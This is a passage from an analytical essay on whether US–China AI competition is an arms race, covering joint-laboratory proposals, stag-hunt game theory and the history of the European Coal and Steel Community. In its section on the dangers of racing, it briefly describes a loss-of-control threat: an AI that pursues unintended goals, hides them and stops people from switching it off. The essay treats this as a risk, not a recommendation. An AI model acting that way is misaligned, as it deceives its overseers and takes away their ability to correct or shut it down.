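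But a model, unlike a missile, costs almost nothing to copy. If the leading country always gave its rival a copy, neither could gain a decisive lead. The leader might, however, hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib propose to solve this by making the joint laboratory the best in the world, so that each country would know it had access to the most advanced models, whatever the other was doing at home.

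The laboratory would merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one. Goldstein and Salib suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek, under the name "OpenSeek". Both governments would channel their AI investment into the laboratory, which would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running AI roughly equally, because a country without computing power could do little with a copy of the best model. Goldstein and Salib do not say how the two governments would make decisions or how either could leave.

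| Plan | Who decides | Leaving or ending | Kind of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Community, as Schuman proposed it | A High Authority whose decisions bind the members | Treaty for fifty years | Supranational, over two whole industries |
| CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) | Board of national representatives, by weighted supermajority | Exit perhaps after seven years, as at CERN; expulsion possible | Supranational in part, over the laboratory only |
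| Blueprint (Abecassis and colleagues) | For the founders to settle | For the founders to settle | Joint project |
| Airbus for AI (Tan and colleagues) | Company managers, in a structure still open | Planned shutdown if it fails | Joint project |
| OpenSeek (Goldstein and Salib) | Not specified | Not specified | Joint project |

Only the CFG plan specifies how members could outvote one of their governments, and those votes would cover only what the joint laboratory does. A French government that lost a vote on releasing a model could still pay Mistral to build a similar one. Under Schuman's plan, by contrast, the High Authority's decisions applied to the members' own mines and mills.

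A supranational authority may not matter much among friendly states. Countries such as Canada and Switzerland don't fear attack from each other. They lack scale, which a joint project can supply without governing its members. An authority matters a great deal between the United States and China, but Goldstein and Salib's plan doesn't include one. If Djeffal was right that the supranational authority produced the trust in the coal and steel community, then their plan, which needs trust most, has no institution to create it.

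### Can they afford it and catch up?

The obvious objection to the three plans without the superpowers is cost. Juijn and colleagues reply that €30–35 billion is comparable to what Europe has planned for its chip industry. They also argue that a large investment is the cautious choice. Buyers mostly choose the best models, so a cheap effort would probably produce a model few people use, while a large one would at least leave data centres that the institution could rent out. Pataki and Reddel, in *EU needs a CERN moment*, accept that the sum is significant but say that Europe would otherwise miss the next technology boom as it missed the last one.

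These replies show more convincingly that a small budget would fail than that this one would succeed. Petropoulos and colleagues note that AI chips last about four years on average and that the initial funding could not sustain the institution indefinitely. Estimates of future costs also vary widely. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, which a group of rich countries could afford. In a note, they cite Aschenbrenner's forecast of hundreds of billions for the same year, which would be too expensive for most of the potential members. They advise caution about their own projection.

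Juijn and colleagues consider it unrealistic to take such a sum from the existing EU budget. They suggest joint borrowing, as the EU did on a far larger scale during the pandemic, or contributions from the Commission, the member states and companies. Borrowing would put taxpayers' money at risk, so they want the institution to earn enough to pay for itself.

Tan and colleagues avoid the problem at first by starting small. They say ten people could build a first product from existing open models in three months, with about $150,000 worth of computing. That seems believable, but this product would be a prototype. The company would eventually have to train its own frontier models, and would then face the same costs as everyone else.

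Money alone might not be enough, because the leading companies keep advancing. *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead* predicts that such a laboratory would end up two or three generations behind unless the leaders paused. Juijn and colleagues at CFG would avoid copying these companies by funding between three and ten research programmes on approaches they neglect, in the hope that one leads to more reliable AI. This is a sensible use of public money, but it makes success less predictable and so weakens the claim that Europe would gain an independent supply of frontier models.

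Abecassis and colleagues are more confident about catching up. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier with less money, and to the fact that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people born in a bridge power who now work in California and would have to be willing to return. Abecassis and colleagues think good salaries, ample computing power and a worthwhile project would persuade many of them.

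A government might also ask why it should build a model when it can download a good one for free. Abecassis and colleagues concede that this may be adequate for many commercial uses, since some open models were only about three months behind the best closed ones in certain abilities. But licences can forbid military use, and Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to stop the release of open models once these become dangerous enough. The case for a partnership therefore depends partly on a forecast about what Washington and Beijing will allow. If that forecast is wrong, a partnership would spend billions on something its members could have had almost for free.

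Tan and colleagues criticize CERN itself as a model because they think research consortia have the wrong incentives for making products and too little access to capital. Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent of the market even in France in July 2025, when ChatGPT had about 80 percent worldwide, so a technically good model is not enough to attract users. CFG would address this by licensing its models to companies, which would turn them into products. Researchers would still make most decisions about what to build, which is what Tan and colleagues object to.

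### Speed, national interests and secrets

Joint projects tend to be slow, and member countries often want the jobs for themselves. Tan and colleagues cite Gaia-X, a European cloud computing project, as a warning about political interference. They would start with four laboratories, allow no permanent national quotas and let managers decide on commercial grounds. Petropoulos and colleagues would set up their laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body that EU law already provides for. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a new treaty organisation would take years.

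EuroHPC is a mixed precedent, though. By the end of 2023 it had only 36 staff and was struggling to hire specialists. Petropoulos and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to restrictions it chose to put on its own hiring, which a new body could avoid.

Speed also affects how much control governments keep. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, written about a project that France, Germany and the Commission were planning, advises against decisions by consensus. A laboratory can act faster if no member has a veto, but a government without one may have to pay for something it opposed, which finance ministries usually dislike. Weighted votes might reassure the biggest contributors but worry the smaller ones.

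Geography causes a similar conflict. Djeffal wanted a network with no dominant centre. Juijn and colleagues say that chips working on the same training run must exchange data very quickly, so spreading them across every member country would waste too much money. They would accept one to five sites for computing and a single hub for researchers. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), the professors Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens also want one research centre, in addition to scattered investments in computing. Most countries would then pay for a laboratory somewhere else. As a partial remedy, Petropoulos and colleagues propose doing the less sensitive research at partner institutions across the member states.

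Europe has moved some way in this direction. On 2 December, the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced a public-private initiative for research on sovereign AI.

A shared laboratory is also a tempting target for spies, and every additional member adds people who could leak its secrets. CFG proposes dividing the work into two tiers. Most research would be open to partners, while the strongest models and the work on cyber defence would stay in secure facilities with vetted staff. This is reasonable, but members would be holding back the material with the most military value, which is the part that matters most for trust under the coal and steel argument.

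Even with these measures, the partnership would still depend on its suppliers. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of which American companies sell. France and Germany already had the mines and mills that they placed under the High Authority, whereas bridge powers would have to keep buying the chips they pool from the United States, the country they are trying to depend on less, and Washington could block the sales. Abecassis and colleagues say that ending this dependence would require investing in chipmaking at the same time, which would raise the cost.

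### Would rivals share their best work?

Goldstein and Salib consider cheating the hardest objection to integration. If the joint laboratory stayed ahead of everyone else, a state that secretly raced alone would gain much less than in the simple game where each state chooses between restraint and racing, because its rival would already have a model nearly as good. This gives the laboratory an advantage over a treaty that only requires both sides to stop, and it would also let them keep the civilian benefits of AI.

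The plan's weak point is that the joint laboratory must stay ahead, which it would do only while both countries kept sending it their best people and most of their money. Either country could take the joint model home, improve it in secret on its own chips and share only its second-best ideas with the laboratory. Mixing the staff would help somewhat, since Chinese researchers would probably notice if the best Americans stopped coming to work, and vice versa, but it would not reveal a data centre that nobody at the laboratory knew about. The two governments would therefore still need some way to inspect each other, though the joint laboratory would make inspection easier.

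The equal division of computing power is another obstacle. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China, so equality would require Washington to give up a large advantage or let Beijing catch up, which American export controls are meant to prevent. Goldstein and Salib answer that the advantage is less valuable than it appears, because it could provoke a preventive attack. They write that peace would mean "giving up a shot at ruling the world". Their argument gives a government reason to consider the offer only if it doubts that it is about to win or that it could survive until then. Its rival would also have to doubt its own chances at about the same time.

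## The case that neither analogy fits

People who reject both analogies doubt that the United States and China are in an arms race, but they also doubt that the two countries will ever share a laboratory. They think states compete over AI much as they compete over other technologies that make an economy richer. On this view, no state will place its AI industry under a common authority, though rivals may agree on particular rules that protect them both.

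### Scholars who use the nuclear comparison

Even among scholars who study AI through nuclear history, most don't call the competition an arms race. Hatz searched academic databases, the web and reference lists for English-language works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear technology, strategy or institutions, and kept the 43 that examined a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations. Some cover governments' first attempts to control nuclear technology, and others deal with strategy between rivals, international institutions, or domestic safety rules.

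According to Hatz, these scholars reject the label for AI as a whole because it is a general-purpose technology, though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military applications. Their agreement carries some weight because the search favoured people who find nuclear history useful. But Hatz relies mainly on a 2019 article by Matthijs Maas for this claim, so it is one expert's reading of the field rather than a count of 43 opinions. And if superintelligence gave its owner the military power that Aschenbrenner expects, its civilian uses would hardly be a reason to reject the label.

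Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful even where the two differ, though critics of the analogy often conclude that they differ too much for the comparison to teach anything. In Hatz's view, theories of deterrence and stability give people precise language for describing these differences, and knowing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. For example, many of the works Hatz reviewed find that inspectors could not monitor software as they monitor nuclear material, which led some of these scholars to propose controls on chips instead. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing. He found that sharing more complex technology required more trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. His finding is a useful warning for anyone planning joint work on AI safety, even though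 warhead locks and language models are very different technologies.

Hatz also thinks that old proposals for international control make bold ideas respectable again. This part of the defence is weaker, because although the physicist Niels Bohr did put such ideas to Churchill and Roosevelt, that shows only that a scientist could get a hearing. None of these uses supports the conclusion politicians usually draw, that states will behave over AI as they behaved over the bomb, because that would also require the causes of their behaviour to match.

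### Innovation and diffusion

Stefka Schmid and colleagues prefer to call the competition an innovation race. In an arms race each side wants more of a weapon that both understand, while in an innovation race each wants to be the first to make something new. Companies do much of the development, and the winner gains customers and influence over technical standards. The loser can often copy the invention a little later, which limits the harm of coming second.

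States may also want AI for prestige. Hatz describes a study by Joslyn Barnhart that compares AI with the Space Race, in which the superpowers competed partly for admiration. A government that mainly wants prestige needs a visible success more than a stockpile.

Calling the competition an innovation race does not make it safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model AI partly as an innovation race, and their model still contains a security dilemma. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) makes the same point about the United States and China.

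Ding departs further from the arms race analogy by arguing that the spread of a general-purpose technology matters more than its invention. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the stronger chemical industry, but American firms adopted machine tools more widely, and Ding credits this with much of America's rise. If AI works the same way, a six-month lead in the best model matters little, and a government should worry less about its rival's largest training run than about whether its own hospitals, factories and small businesses can use existing AI.

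China's public plans fit this account fairly well. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the country's AI+ Initiative aims to put AI to work across industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only as something to "explore", and China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to concentrate the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) adds that China is well placed to apply new technologies at scale, at home and in the Global South. Ding has argued, however, that China spreads technology through its economy less well than its research record suggests.

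China's shortage of advanced chips weakens this evidence. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that a diffusion strategy suits China's strengths, such as its industrial base and plentiful data. A country with few advanced chips and less capital would probably choose diffusion even if its leaders badly wanted AGI, and they might change course once they had more chips. Several heads of Chinese AI companies have said they are aiming for AGI.

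Some in the Trump administration also think in terms of diffusion. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* likens such a victory to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. Two countries competing for customers can both grow richer, and neither has a reason to strike first. But if AI soon does most AI research, the country with the best model may also overtake its rival in every industry that uses AI. Ding and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI can improve itself, and cases from the age of machine tools cannot settle that question.

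### Rules without a common authority

If states are competing for markets, they may not need a High Authority to keep the peace, but they would still need some common rules. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes a Cambridge project that analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, among them the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. The researchers found similar priorities, including accountability for algorithms, help for workers, data protection and the use of AI in health care, although they had reason to expect the documents to split along geopolitical lines.

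Regional bodies use different methods to make AI decisions open to scrutiny. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials who authorise a system before anyone uses it. The South-East Asian group ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI has affected a decision about them, and the African Union asks for explanations that make sense locally. Turbov calls such rules functionally equivalent because people can examine and challenge a decision under each of them. Governments could recognise each other's rules without adopting the same ones or having a central body impose them.

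This is a real alternative to the coal and steel model, but it deals with the easier problems. Ministers lose little by endorsing data protection or health care. None of the shared priorities is an enforced rule, and none would stop a government from training a dangerous model. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) comes closer to the hard case. It argues that the two countries can make the race safer even though the United States does not trust China, share its best models or slow down. Whether they could also agree to slow down depends on what each would lose by stopping.

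### The stag hunt

The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined hunters who can catch a stag only if they all work together, although each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who trusts the others goes after the stag, and one who expects them to wander off takes a rabbit. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A player who expects the others to cooperate does best by cooperating too, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma.

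Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that AI is a stag hunt. Only one side can enjoy the prize in a race, they say, but one country's use of an AI model takes little away from another's, and anyone can download the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. For them, the "stag" is partly the commercial benefit of AI and partly avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other.

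Their conclusion may be right, but it does not follow from the fact that countries can share a model. Even if two countries run the same model, they cannot each be militarily stronger than the other. To see whether the game is a stag hunt, one has to compare what each side gains by winning with what both lose by racing.

The arms race payoff table can be extended to do this. Suppose each state that races adds an expected loss of *c* for both states. For example, if one racer creates a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would lower each side's payoff by 30, *c* is 3. A's payoff again comes first.

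| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −3 − *c*, 5 − *c* |
| **A races** | 5 − *c*, −3 − *c* | 1 − 2*c*, 1 − 2*c* |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 − *c* by racing, so restraint is better once *c* is above 2. If B races, A gets −3 − *c* by restraining and 1 − 2*c* by racing, so restraint is better only once *c* is above 4. When *c* is below 2, A should race whatever B does, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is between 2 and 4, A does best by matching B, which makes the game a stag hunt. When *c* is above 4, A should restrain whatever B does.

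A's best choice now depends on whether it trusts B to restrain. Let *c* be 3, and let *p* again be the probability that B restrains. If A restrains, it gets 3 if B restrains and −6 if B races, or 9*p* − 6 on average. If A races, it gets 2 or −5, or 7*p* − 5 on average. Restraint is better for A if *p* is more than one half. Good evidence that China was not racing would therefore be enough to change Washington's choice, which no evidence about China could have done in the original table.

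*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result. In its model, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes a threshold, which depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good victory is. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 percent, because a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 balances a 10 percent chance of losing 9. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. If the rival races, restraint is never the better choice unless disaster is certain, because only the winner's AI can cause disaster and a second racer adds no danger. The table above assumes that a second racer adds as much danger as the first. Its result above 4 depends on that assumption, but the stag hunt appears either way.

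The severity of defeat still matters in a stag hunt. Suppose losing the race meant living under a foreign dictatorship, so that the −3 in the table became −13. With *c* at 3, the game would still be a stag hunt, but A would have to be more than eleven-twelfths sure of B's restraint, rather than one half. Aschenbrenner's fears about a Chinese victory therefore make an agreement much harder to reach, but don't rule it out.

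### Three dangers of racing

The size of *c* depends on what could go wrong. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, name three dangers: the United States might lose the race, the race might start a war, and the winner might lose control of its AI. Losing is already in the table as the −3. War and loss of control would hurt both sides, so they belong in *c*.

A race could cause a war in several ways. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but nobody has a reliable measure of AI, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. One of them might not know that hackers had already broken into its systems. A weaker nuclear power that feared falling behind might let AI decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for such automation. Taiwan makes these risks worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already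 in dispute.

Rendall and colleagues are more cautious about predicting a deliberate attack to stop a rival's superintelligence. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country. An attack would be more likely if they could see the rival's AI improving itself rapidly.

Loss of control has no precedent in earlier arms races. An AI might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and a capable one would have a reason to hide this and to stop anyone from switching it off. Racing makes the problem worse because safety takes time, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, and because secrecy keeps scientists in different countries from working on the problem together. Even careful governments will disagree about what is safe, and if several of them can build the system, the least worried one will decide for everyone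 whether to build it.

Rendall and colleagues also reject Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and use the lead for safety. They point out that an American monopoly could give an American leader the permanent power that Aschenbrenner feared a dictator would gain. The plan also assumes that Washington would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. They put more hope in joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if treaties fail. Such research would help whoever finished first, but it can also hasten deployment, as in Stafford and colleagues' model, so it would do most good alongside some agreement about when to deploy.

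### Leaders disagree about the risk

The stag hunt argument works only if both governments believe that racing is dangerous. Suppose A's leaders think *c* is 3, while B's think it is 1. B will race whatever A does. A knows this, so it races too, because racing gives it −5 and restraint gives it −6. An agreement fails if either government doubts the danger, or if one wrongly believes that the other does.

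Such disagreement is easy to find. Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, according to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, and China's president, Xi Jinping, has spoken of losing control of AI. But speeches are poor evidence of what a leader would risk. Experts are divided too. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. One reader of the LessWrong post commented that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value victory much more than the country would. The post's author thought this might be true of company heads but probably not of government officials.

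RAND, an American research institute, kept the older diagnosis in the title of its 2025 model, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. By contrast, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in November, in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. The second part of their article adds that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release such models. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint depends on each side being confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust. In the table's terms, inspections would raise *p*, and warning signs agreed in advance might bring the two governments'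 estimates of *c* closer together.

An agreement also has to be worthwhile for both countries. Salib (2026) warns in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently second. In the table, with *c* at 3, a state that races against a restrained rival gets 2. If permanent second place made mutual restraint worth only 1 to China, China would race even if it were certain that the United States would not. Salib proposes that Washington threaten to throttle trade to get China to accept a mutual deal. An earlier article in Lawfare argued that a truce makes the most sense when the race is close, because both countries would then get powerful AI at about the same time and the balance of power would survive.

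### Does talk of a race create one?

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race carries risks separate from those of an actual race. Thilo Hagendorff took this up in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), arguing that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely. The stag hunt shows how talk alone could have this effect. If American officials keep promising to race, Beijing will think American restraint less likely, and at some point racing will become its best choice too. In a prisoner's dilemma, such talk would not affect Beijing's choice, because racing would be its best option whatever the United States did.

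Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues returned to the subject in 2026, and a co-author set out much of their evidence in the Transformer article. American companies have used the idea of a race to seek funding and oppose regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would hand China the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents the same argument among politicians, including Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to "beat China" by innovating instead of adopting European-style regulations.

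It is harder to show that talk of a race changed policy. The Biden administration used the race to justify withholding chips, and the Trump administration has used it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible. Since the same slogan has supported opposite policies, it probably determined neither. It can also work against the companies that use it. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), treating AI as a matter of national security encourages the government to review and license American models.

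The evidence that American talk of a race affects China is thinner still. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of Washington's AI plan, about a race for "global dominance", made things harder for people in China who wanted safety rules. The complaint is believable, but it is only one remark. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, has better evidence that China reacts to American actions. After the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, Huawei began rebuilding China's chip supply chain, and Beijing later restricted exports of critical minerals. But these were responses to restrictions, and China would have had reason to respond however Washington described them. If race talk contributed, it probably did so by making the restrictions easier to adopt.

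Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They compare it to earlier exaggerations of foreign threats, the best known of which is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The claim is plausible for superintelligence but not for AI in general, since China described AI in its 2017 plan as a new focus of international competition.

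In 2018, GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults to test how messages about an AI arms race affect public opinion (*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 2019). All respondents were told that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning. Some then read a short article urging the United States to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, accompanied by either a quotation from Elon Musk or an appeal to common humanity from Stephen Hawking. The call to stay ahead did not noticeably raise support for more spending on military AI, and only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, lowering support by 27 percent.

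Even the people who read no article had heard that a race was beginning, so the experiment could only measure the effect of a further message and does not show that race talk is harmless. Oddly, Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not, so the result may depend partly on who gave the warning. And the respondents were members of the public, while the theory is about governments.

Later polls suggest that Americans value leading in AI but would risk that lead for stricter rules. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. But in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters asked to choose in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *Governing Artificial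 Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people judged policies whose features varied at random. On average, they favoured safety over innovation and international over national regulation. The preference for safety in China was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

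## What the Coal and Steel Community did

Djeffal's comparison depends on the claim that a common authority over coal and steel was a key factor in getting France and Germany to trust each other in the 1950s. The Community lasted fifty years, leaving a long record to check this claim against. Historians who have studied it mostly find that the High Authority did much less than its founders intended. They disagree about how much this matters, since France and Germany stayed at peace anyway.

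### The Ruhr

Before the war, western Germany's coal mines and steelworks, above all those in the Ruhr, were the strongest heavy industry in Europe. *Changes in the Structure of Coal and Steel Industries under the ECSC* (Poelmans, 2012) describes how the Allies changed their minds about what to do with them. In September 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury Secretary, wanted to divide Germany into several states, dismantle its heavy industry and hand its mining centres to neighbours or an international body. But a hungry and idle western Germany might turn to the Soviet Union, and the rest of Western Europe was recovering slowly without German industry. In 1947 the United States raised the limits on what West German factories could produce.

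This alarmed France. Jean Monnet, who was in charge of rebuilding the French economy, planned to expand French steelmaking with coal from the Ruhr, and the plan worked best if the Allies kept restricting German steelmakers. In April 1949 the United States, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg set up an International Authority for the Ruhr to supervise its coal and steel. A month later the western occupation zones became the Federal Republic of Germany, and the new state would clearly gain the power to govern itself gradually.

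That September the Western allies asked France to propose a lasting solution for the German industries, in time for a conference in London on 10 May 1950. Monnet expected the Americans to raise the German steel limits again or abolish them if France arrived without a proposal. Schuman announced the plan on 9 May.

The West German government had its own reasons to agree. It found the Allied controls humiliating and wanted the rights of a sovereign state. Schuman's plan would replace one-sided supervision of West Germany with a single authority over both French and German mills. France, which was about to lose its control over German industry, was offering to share it.

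### From the Declaration to the treaty

In the *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, published by the European Union, Schuman proposed that each government appoint the same number of people to the High Authority. The High Authority would modernise the two industries, supply coal and steel to all member states on identical terms, and improve workers' living conditions. Customs duties between members would end immediately. A common production and investment plan and a fund for restructuring companies would soften the change. Schuman called his proposal a first step towards a European federation. He did not propose to abolish the controls on Germany, and the High Authority was to respect the Ruhr Authority's powers for as long as they lasted.

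Six governments then negotiated a treaty in less than a year, weakening the plan considerably. *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) reports that the governments wanted supplies for their own industries, and that few wanted a European planner. French producers fought for good access to German coal, while Belgian, Dutch and Italian companies asked for subsidies and time to adjust. The Dutch government insisted on a Council of Ministers that could restrain the High Authority.

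The United States did not take part in the talks but had considerable influence on them. Robert Bowie, an American antitrust lawyer who advised the US High Commissioner in Germany, drafted the articles on cartels and monopoly power. Leucht (2008), drawing on archives in five countries, interprets the whole treaty as the product of cooperation among transatlantic policy networks.

### What the High Authority could do

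The six signed the Treaty of Paris on 18 April 1951. CVCE, a Luxembourg archive on European integration, publishes the text as *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951). The High Authority had nine members, at most two from any one country, who served for six years and decided by majority. They could not accept instructions from any government, and each government promised not to try to influence them.

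"Pooling" coal and steel meant setting common rules on who could buy them, at what price and with what subsidies. Wages stayed largely outside these rules, and so did most trade policy towards the rest of the world. Article 83 left ownership of the mines and mills unchanged, whether private or state. When the German steelmaker Krupp got into financial trouble in 1967, the West German government rescued it with a loan of 400 million marks.

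| Field | What the High Authority could do | Whose consent it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | Tax coal and steel production at up to 1 percent of its average value | Nobody's; two-thirds of the Council for a higher rate |
| Investment | Lend to companies, demand their plans in advance, and forbid outside finance for a plan that relied on illegal subsidies | Nobody's |
| Prices | Make companies publish prices; set maximum prices, or minimum prices in a crisis | Nobody's, but it had to consult the Council |
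| Cartels and mergers | Declare cartels void, refuse mergers, and break up companies that had merged illegally | Nobody's |
| Surplus | Declare a "manifest crisis", set production quotas and fine companies that exceeded them | A majority of the Council, normally including a large producer |
| Shortage | Divide coal and steel among the member states | Nobody's, once the Council had failed to agree unanimously on a plan |

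The founders expected shortages, and they gave the High Authority more freedom to deal with them than with surpluses. If ministers could not agree on how to share scarce coal, the High Authority would allocate it according to each country's consumption and exports, wherever the coal came from. France feared that Germany would keep Ruhr coal for its own steelworks, and this rule would have prevented that. In a surplus, the High Authority could limit production only if most of the ministers agreed.

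The High Authority could also require companies to report on their business, and it could send officials to check. In each country, these officials had the same powers as its tax inspectors. A company that hid information or lied faced a fine of up to 1 percent of its annual turnover.

Two bodies besides the Council kept the High Authority in check. An Assembly of 78 members, drawn from the national parliaments, could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote. A Court of seven judges could annul the High Authority's decisions if a government or an affected company appealed, though the judges could not normally question its assessment of economic conditions. The High Authority had few ways to punish a government that broke the rules. If two-thirds of the Council agreed, it could withhold money from that government or let the other members discriminate against its coal and steel.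 The treaty had no clause allowing a member to leave early.

### The economic record

The common market for coal opened in February 1953, and the one for steel three months later. The six countries increased their crude steel production by 43 percent, from 41.9 million tonnes in 1952 to 59.8 million in 1957. Gilbert Mathieu reviewed the Community's record in *Le Monde* in 1970 and found that steel trade between the members had grown tenfold.

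The Community probably caused little of this growth. Europe was rebuilding, the Korean War had raised world demand for steel, and households were starting to buy cars and other durable goods. Alter and Steinberg point out that the six members had no tariffs or quotas on coal and steel in force in 1953, so abolishing them was mainly symbolic. The economist William Diebold concluded in 1959 that the Community itself had hardly changed the pattern of production or trade. The historian John Gillingham wrote in 1991 that "the economic impact of the community was slight."

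Estimates of trade costs, which cover everything that makes trading between countries expensive, are another reason for caution in crediting the Community with growth that might have happened without it. *The economic consequences of geopolitical fragmentation* (2024) finds that these costs fell steadily until 1989 within both Cold War blocs, including the eastern one, which had no High Authority. Western countries were also opening to partners outside Europe then. The estimates cover the trade of whole blocs, so they cannot isolate the Community's effect on coal and steel.

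Technology and geography probably changed the two industries more than the Community did. The region from the Ruhr to northern France made 91 percent of the Community's steel in 1952 but 73 percent in 1967, because companies were building new steelworks on the coast, where ships could bring cheap ore and coal from overseas. The number of coal companies fell from 149 to 73 over the same period, according to Poelmans.

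Governments also broke the rules regularly. France kept controlling its domestic steel prices, which the treaty forbade, and gave its steelmakers cheap loans. Italy kept its exemptions after the five-year transition had ended. Companies had to publish their prices, but many charged different ones. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most were not complying and decided to tolerate differences of up to 2.5 percent. French and Italian steel producers challenged this tolerance in the Court and won. Alter and Steinberg find it ironic that the High Authority was the only party that anyone really held to the rules.

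The verdict that the Community was "mainly a paper tiger" is a little harsh on the Court. *Distribution of Power and Ordered Competition* (Carret, 2023) describes several cases in which judges made governments change their policies. West Germany paid its underground miners a tax-free bonus, which kept German coal artificially cheap, and a group of Dutch mining companies sued. In 1961 the Court ruled that the bonus was an illegal subsidy. A year earlier it had upheld the High Authority's orders against special railway rates for coal in France and Germany, despite appeals from the German government and many companies. Enforcement was slow, however. The Dutch first challenged the bonus in 1956, and Germany did not repeal it until 1964.

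Cartels were a more serious failure, because breaking up the large German coal and steel groups had been one of France's main aims. The treaty banned agreements to fix prices or share markets. The Allies had begun to split up the German groups, but they relaxed the effort in 1952 and had given it up by 1958. In the 1960s, German steel companies openly made multi-year agreements to share the market. In the 1970s and 1980s, Community officials themselves worked with an association of steelmakers to hand out production quotas, the kind of arrangement Monnet had wanted to abolish.

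The Community did more for workers. Mathieu credited it with helping finance 112,500 homes over fifteen years, paying half the cost of moving laid-off miners and steelworkers into other jobs, and spending $150 million to create about 100,000 jobs. The levy helped pay for this aid and for research. A government could have provided these benefits without giving up any sovereignty.

### The coal crisis of 1958–59

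The High Authority's most important test was a surplus of coal. Cheap oil and American coal were replacing European coal, which was expensive to mine. TIME magazine reported more than 14 million tons of unsold coal in the Ruhr and 7 million in Belgium, whose old mines were the weakest in the Community. The Ruhr mines had laid off 20,000 men. The High Authority asked the Council to declare a manifest crisis so that it could set production quotas and restrict imports.

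The Council met in Strasbourg on 14 May 1959. *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan* (Laybourn, 1959) reports that those three governments voted against the plan and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for it. Under the treaty's voting rules, the plan would have passed if either France or Germany had changed sides. It would still have failed if only Italy had, because the majority had to include a large producer.

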